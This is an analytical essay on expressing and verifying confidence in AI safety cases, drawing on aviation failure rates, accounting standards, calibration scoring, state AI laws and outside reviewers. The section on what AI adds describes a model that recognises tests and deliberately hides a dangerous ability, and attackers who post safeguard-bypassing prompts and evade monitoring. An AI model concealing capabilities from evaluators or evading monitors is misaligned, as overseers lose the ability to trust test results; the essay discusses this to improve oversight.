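Testing can replace opinion for some components, but it is impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), which collects safety thresholds from many industries, lists aviation guidance that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made this argument about safety-critical software in the early 1990s.

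The electronics standard IEC 61508 sets a maximum failure rate for each of its four safety integrity levels, and the same difficulty arises at the upper end. The table gives the limits Zamalloa-Chion lists for equipment in frequent or continuous use, with the testing time the 3/n rule implies.

| Safety integrity level | Maximum dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
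|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

A company could test 100 units for about four months to support level 1, but nobody could test for level 4 directly. Feakins and colleagues describe how companies instead use a risk assessment to determine which level the system needs, then work out how to achieve it. For software, IEC 61508 recommends development and checking techniques for each level, with stricter ones at the higher levels. The aviation software standard DO-178C similarly sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. One objective is to ensure that developers can verify each low-level requirement.

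This gives engineers techniques to follow, and inspectors can check that they followed them. But following the techniques for level 4 does not measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. The link between the techniques and that rate rests on expert judgement and experience with earlier systems. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about the levels.

They see a possible equivalent in the safety levels that AI developers have set for themselves, and think shared standards behind those levels would be useful. The levels currently describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require, but don't include failure rates. AI developers also lack a long record connecting particular training methods to particular rates of harm. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the older quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because the systems are so complex and uncertain.

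Zamalloa-Chion favours very strict limits on AI risk but does not want "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". This worry is reasonable, because if a regulator demanded a risk figure of one in ten million and no available test could support it, developers would have to derive it from an argument that was far more likely than that to be wrong.

### What AI adds to the problem

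More testing usually reduces doubt, but it can't rule out a model that recognises tests and deliberately fails them. Suppose an assessor begins with an 80% probability that a model lacks a dangerous ability, 19% that it has the ability and would reveal it in testing, and 1% that it has the ability and would hide it. If the tests find nothing, the second possibility is eliminated. The probability that the model lacks the ability rises to 98.8%, and the probability that it is hiding the ability rises to 1.2%. More tests of the same kind would leave both figures unchanged, because an incapable model and a concealing one would produce the same results. Reaching the 99.3% in the seven-day example would require another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

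Attackers also respond to the system, unlike physical causes of failure such as metal fatigue. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 attempts describes only the attempts made during the test. If somebody later finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards and posts it online, most attempts might succeed the next day. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers also try to avoid detection, which makes the monitoring step in the paper's example particularly doubtful.

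Barrett and colleagues identify a circular problem in monitoring for unknown attacks. The developer monitors for these attacks because it can't test for them in advance. The monitoring will be imperfect, so someone has to assess the remaining risk. But that means estimating how likely and how harmful the unknown attacks are, which the monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society is resilient enough to absorb an attack that nobody foresaw.

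One advantage AI has over aircraft is that it can accumulate hours of use much faster. A million copies of a model running day and night for three months would accumulate more than two billion hours, not far short of the three billion in the aviation example. These hours could support claims of very low rates for ordinary failures that the developer can recognise. They are much weaker evidence about a harm that needs a rare trigger, because every copy has the same flaw and the trigger may not have occurred yet. The hours also accumulate only after the developer has decided to release the model.

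By the time the record is long enough to be useful, the developer may have replaced the model. The developer can then apply the record to the new model only by arguing that the two models are similar enough. This is difficult when the new model is more capable, because the extra capability is why it needs a new safety case.

Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether developers' estimates are calibrated. Suppose ten developers each state every year, with 99.9% confidence, that their models will not cause a catastrophe that year. If the risks are independent and 99.9% is correct, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 90%. If the correct figure is 99%, meaning the developers have understated the risk tenfold, the chance is still 37%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the developers' figure over the lower one by only about 2.5 to 1.

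### Predictions that events can test

Developers could instead be judged on predictions that can be checked within months. Many components of a safety case imply such predictions. A developer could predict how many serious incidents it will record next quarter, whether outside testers will get past its safeguards within 100 hours, or whether a tougher later test will reveal an ability that the first did not. It could also predict what reviewers will conclude. If Anthropic had given a 90% probability that METR would judge the argument about automated research in its February report adequate, that prediction would have failed.

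The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A developer that says 90% every time but is right only 75% of the time will average 0.21. If it had said 75%, it would have averaged about 0.19, so the score rewards developers for stating what they really believe.

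Telling a good forecaster from an overconfident one takes a fair number of predictions. If a developer makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence and is well calibrated, it has only about a 4% chance of getting 15 or fewer right. If it is really right 75% of the time, that chance is about 59%, so a test that flags scores of 15 or fewer would catch it a little more often than not. With 100 predictions, a similar test would almost always catch it. Several teams making a few dozen predictions with each new model could reach 100 within a year or two, provided they record the predictions in advance and can't quietly drop the failures.

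Higher levels of confidence take much longer to check. To show that shutdown drills meet their deadline at least 99.3% of the time, a developer would need about 430 drills without a failure. A developer could be well calibrated about drills and incident counts and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, which depend on different things. A good record on 90% predictions therefore gives only modest support to the same team's 99.9% claim about a catastrophe, though a poor record is a good reason to distrust that claim.

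## What developers gain and lose from a shared definition

A developer that never publishes a probability can't build up a bad record of predictions, and nobody can catch it claiming 95% when its own staff believe 80%. Using a word such as "low" carries little legal or commercial risk, because a critic must establish what the word means before proving the claim false.

Vague confidence words put careful developers at a disadvantage. Suppose one company privately puts the chance that its model will not enable a $1 billion cyberattack this year at 99%, and a rival puts the chance for its own model at 90%. Both can write "high confidence", so the first company gets no credit for being safer. An insurer covering the loss would expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year for the first company and $100 million for the rival. If the words had defined meanings, the insurer could charge the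 two companies different premiums, and a regulator could decide which to inspect first.

A shared definition gives a careful developer an advantage only if something stops a less careful rival from writing "99%" too. The rival can write a number as easily as a word, so the case for a shared definition depends on how people with a stake in the answer apply it. Accountants have tried both rules that use numbers and rules that use words.

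### How accountants read "probable"

Under the American accounting rule on uncertain losses, a company facing a lawsuit must record the loss in advance if it is "probable" and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The rule gives no percentage for "probable", or for "remote", its word for a slight chance. *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (Nelson, 2002) reviews studies of how auditors interpret such words. Audit managers disagreed widely about what probabilities the words conveyed, and their readings of "probable" shifted between contexts in ways the officials who issued the rule had not intended.

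Incentives can also change how people interpret these words. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether a client could use an aggressive reporting method, one that favoured management's interests. The answer depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". For some auditors, a "yes" would justify the aggressive method, and for others a "no" would. The experiment also varied how risky the client was to take on.

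Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors allowed the aggressive method when a client was moderately risky but insisted on the conservative one when the client was very risky. In both cases, they interpreted "reasonably estimated" in whichever way supported their decision. The auditors seem to have chosen the outcome first and the interpretation second. A reviewer of a safety case could do the same with "low", depending on whether they were more worried about losing the client or missing a disaster.

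Accounting defines one phrase numerically: "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%. But numbers have not clearly made auditors more consistent. In one experiment that Nelson reviewed, auditors agreed more when they rated risks in numbers, but in two others they agreed more when they used phrases. He concluded that replacing phrases with numerical thresholds does not materially improve how accurately a standard communicates.

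This seems to conflict with the climate experiments, in which printing the range beside the word helped readers a lot, but the tasks were different. The climate readers only had to recover what an author meant, whereas the auditors had to judge a risk. An auditor can know that the threshold is 50% and still not know whether a particular lawsuit is above it. A defined scale for AI safety would therefore probably help the people who read reports more than the people who write them.

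### Three ways to pass without being safer

A developer whose claim falls short of a threshold can improve its safeguards. It can also narrow the claim, read the evidence more generously, or pick a different calculation.

The easiest way for a developer to meet a standard's threshold is to narrow the claim. Suppose a standard reserves "high confidence" for claims with a probability of at least 95%, and a developer estimates a 90% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophic attack. If the risk is steady, the chance of getting through three months is the fourth root of 0.90, or about 97.4%. The developer can then use the phrase honestly by writing "this quarter" instead of "this year", without changing its model.

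Accounting has a well-known equivalent. Under the American rule on leases that Nelson discusses, a lease that lasts at least 75% of an asset's economic life gets stricter treatment. A company leasing a machine with a ten-year life can avoid that by signing for seven years and five months. Nelson and two colleagues collected 515 examples of clients' attempts to manage earnings from 253 audit managers and partners. The auditors rarely demanded a correction when a client had arranged a transaction to satisfy a precise rule, even if the rule came with a warning that its criteria didn't fit every case. Clients made fewer such arrangements under imprecise rules, probably because they couldn't be sure the auditor would accept them.

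However, the same survey also found that auditors were relatively likely to demand a correction when clients had not arranged their transactions around a precise rule. A separate survey of 93 audit partners found that unambiguous standards strengthened their position in negotiations. Precision therefore helps the reviewer if the standard also specifies what the claim must cover. For AI, this would mean fixing the time span, the model versions and the size of the harm as well as the meaning of the confidence word. A developer that can redraw the categories itself has more room to work around the definition. According to its contents list, Anthropic's August 2026 report updated two of the company's thresholds, for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can be sensible when a company has learned something, but readers then need the result under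 the old threshold as well as the new one.

Reading the evidence more generously is harder to detect. In two experiments with professional tax preparers, described in Nelson's review, Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) tested whether a strict numerical threshold for how well supported a tax position must be would make preparers less aggressive than a vague verbal one. Under the verbal standard, preparers justified aggressive positions by interpreting the standard loosely. They couldn't do this with the numerical threshold, so they took a more favourable view of the evidence instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive. If the threshold had been 40%, a preparer who might otherwise have given a position a 30% chance in court would have found reasons to give it 45%.

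The new standard was stricter as well as numerical, so the experiments can't show the effect of replacing a word with an equally strict number. Tax preparers also work for clients who want to pay less tax, so they resemble a developer's own safety team more than an outside reviewer. The result is still discouraging, because AI assessors have even more freedom in weighing evidence than tax preparers, who can at least look up earlier cases.

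One reply is that a reviewer who reads "95%" can ask which test supports it, whereas a dispute over "high confidence" might never get beyond what the phrase means. Nelson concluded that precise standards are more likely to restrain aggressive reporting where the client has little other latitude. A threshold would therefore need accompanying rules about evidence, like those that limit what petroleum engineers can infer from a similar reservoir.

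Finally, a developer can choose the estimator, the method that turns evidence into a figure. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to misuse a model and one succeeds. The observed failure rate is 1 in 3,000, but the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 630. If the standard requires a rate "below 1 in 1,000", the developer passes only by using the observed rate. Shell made a similar choice when it moved its mature fields to a more generous estimate. The remedy is to name the method in the standard or make developers register it before they see the results.

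Closing all three gaps would take many rules, but practitioners can misapply or miss parts of a very detailed standard. Nelson found that people cope with complicated tasks by ignoring information or combining it crudely. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that people determined to game rules will always manage it. He was discussing the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left because he thought the industry's path was unacceptable. Robinson wants companies to look beyond specific rules and laws to their culture. A definition would probably do little at a company whose managers want a particular answer. It could still matter at a company where staff disagree, because an employee who thinks the figure is 80% would have a clear reason to object to a phrase that means 95%.

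### What the law asks developers to say

American states have begun to regulate how developers describe catastrophic risk, mostly by requiring disclosure and penalising falsehood. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) on 29 September 2025. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, it forbids developers of frontier models to make "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

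The ban doesn't come with a scale of confidence words, so a claim that a risk is "low" is hard to prove false. A shared definition would make this easier. If "low" meant below 1% and a company's internal estimate was 5%, a prosecutor would no longer need an expert to explain what "low" means. The exemption would still protect a company that honestly and reasonably believed the risk was 0.5% but turned out to be wrong.

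The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in Anthropic's safeguards against its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, it then retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". A shared definition would settle what probability the original rating meant, but not whether a reasonable company would have checked that the filters were on, which could be difficult to decide.

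The penalties are also modest. Amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists $500 billion of computing deals among the company's recent actions, so a fine of that size would hardly affect its plans. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits would probably matter more to it.

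A commenter quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Defined words would strengthen that incentive, because they make false statements easier to identify. The best reply is to require companies to make statements about risk. Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But a developer can comply with vague words. California dropped public disclosure of the risk assessments for models that companies use internally, according to the Assembly's analysis. Summaries of those assessments go to a state emergency office in confidence.

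Companies can respond to legal duties by putting less into the documents that the law covers. Calvin complains, in a passage thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If defined words were compulsory only in a compliance document, a developer could keep that document short and make its more interesting claims elsewhere in ordinary English. To prevent this, the definitions would have to apply wherever the developer makes those claims.

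Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set measurable tiers for each serious risk and to justify their criteria for accepting a risk. Each developer defines its own tiers and can express its estimates in words or numbers, so two developers can follow the code and still mean different things by "unlikely".

Illinois has taken a similar approach to thresholds. According to Skadden, a developer's framework must set out the developer's own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. Illinois also introduced an annual independent audit of large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York required such an audit when the law passed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises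 the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied, on any material deviations, and on its internal controls. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following its framework, even if many of the words in it are undefined.

None of the duties that these law firms describe includes defining a confidence word, but a shared definition could still matter in Illinois. The law there requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If a respected body published a scale and most auditors adopted it, a developer that refused to use it might have to explain why.

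Developers also face pressure from investors under securities law. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document an American company submits to the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over untrue statements of material fact in such a filing, but opinions get more protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

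"We have high confidence that the risk is low" is an opinion. If the company has published a definition of "high confidence" as 90% or more, an internal memo giving 70% would be strong evidence that the opinion wasn't sincere. A cautious lawyer might advise the company not to adopt the definition or, worse, advise staff not to write down their estimates, which would leave the company's own managers knowing less about the risk. An exemption like California's is the best available solution, because it lets a company publish an honest figure without promising that it is right. It would work better if the law also treated a written record of internal disagreement as evidence of good faith.

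### Reviewers who need the developer's permission

Outside reviewers could check whether the evidence supports a developer's confidence words, but the reviewers' own wording depends partly on their contracts. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August report sixteen days apart, under quite different terms.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not alter any conclusion. This is reassuring about the review but less reassuring about the arrangement, because if a company vetoed one review in five, the four published reviews could still truthfully include a statement that the company had removed nothing.

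For the November review, Anthropic could redact information that was not already public. These terms didn't let outsiders check the evidence, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

The newer terms do not apply to every reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic announced in October 2026:

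- Reviewers in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in this tier.
- Reviewers in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their work, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Six of its staff have company hardware and office space, though customer data and the architecture of the models remain off limits.

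Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Developers' fear that disclosure could help rivals has some basis. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's heavy redactions to METR's November work on the pace of research made that work harder for others to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would have increased the risk by giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. His argument works for technical details, but it is much weaker for a reviewer's probability that a safety claim is true, since a rival could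 hardly speed up its research by learning that METR's figure was 85%. A standard could therefore let developers redact evidence but forbid them to redact the reviewer's rating.

Developers also choose their reviewers. In Illinois, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, much like the auditors with moderately risky clients in the 1996 experiment. Merely having a review can also create false comfort. Nelson describes a study in which auditors thought their choices were easier to justify after consulting another partner, however closely they had followed the partner's advice.

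One partial solution is for a single reviewer to assess several companies together. METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot on the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reviewer that uses a word for one company has to be ready to defend using it, or not using it, for the other three. This makes the assessments somewhat comparable even before anyone agrees on a scale, but that benefit would be lost if the companies hired different reviewers.

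### Who could write the definition

Four kinds of body could publish a scale and keep it up to date.

| Body | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Its members have the evidence and could start soon | The members would define the words that limit their own claims |
| Standards organisation | Auditors, insurers and critics can take part | It works slowly and relies on others to adopt the result |
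| Government institute | Its staff can test models and have no product to sell | It usually can't compel anyone to use the scale |
| Regulator | It can require the scale and penalise misuse | It might fix the numbers before anyone knows how to meet them |

The conflict of interest in an industry body is real. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI safety levels by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections and said it had "ruled out" that the model needed the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy didn't publicly define that level. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the new one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise also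 covered detailed warning signs. A company may have good reasons to revise its definitions, but it shouldn't be able to change them alone if other companies' claims depend on them.

Independent experts are hard to find because few people know the field and many of them move between jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) studied how California should implement SB 53. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it, one member of the writing group had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state emergency office that receives incident reports, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI. They disclosed these moves. A committee on confidence words would draw on the same small group of people, so it would need disclosure rules like those for the competent person in mining.

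There is a reasonable argument for not setting a definition yet. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends vague, preliminary commitments as a kind of minimum viable product that a company can try out and improve. He warns that regulation, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived if it comes too early. He suggests that critics focus less on lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

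A committee could write a first version of the scale in a few weeks and correct it after a year of use, and companies would learn from trying to apply it. Revisions could make older and newer reports hard to compare, as happened when the climate panel removed the numbers from "high confidence", so each report could state which edition of the scale it uses.

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. A shared vocabulary fits this approach quite well, because companies would keep their methods and officials would have definite claims to verify. The state could let a standards organisation in which developers are a minority of members write the scale, and limit its own role to requiring large developers to use it.

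### Publishing numbers alone

Until somebody requires a scale, the first developer to publish numbers takes a commercial risk. If it reports a 2% chance of a catastrophe this year and a less careful rival writes "low" for a 5% chance, the headlines will be about the developer that published the 2% figure. Customers who compare the two reports may well choose the riskier developer.

A rival's sales team could use a developer's published probability to promote its own models. Something similar already happens with safeguards. In a public reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei writes that Anthropic's biological filters block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.

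Amodei's general answer is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. There is some evidence that this works, since other leading developers released their own safety policies after Anthropic published one in 2023. But a policy document is easy to copy, and each company could choose its own wording. A company that followed a leader in honestly reporting 2% would have to publish its own figure, which might be worse.

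The first company to publish such figures would also face people who distrust them on principle. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers on environmental risk who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, urges readers to question the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Readers can follow this good advice only if the developer publishes its assumptions with the number, and they would be right to distrust a bare "2%".

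A developer could reduce the risk of being the first to publish by starting with figures that can't produce an alarming headline, such as how sure it is of meeting its shutdown deadline. Several companies could also agree to publish on the same day. California could use its confidential summaries to ask every large developer for probabilities on a common scale, and publish only the range, without names. If one developer's "low" meant a much higher probability than everyone else's, both that developer and the state would then know.
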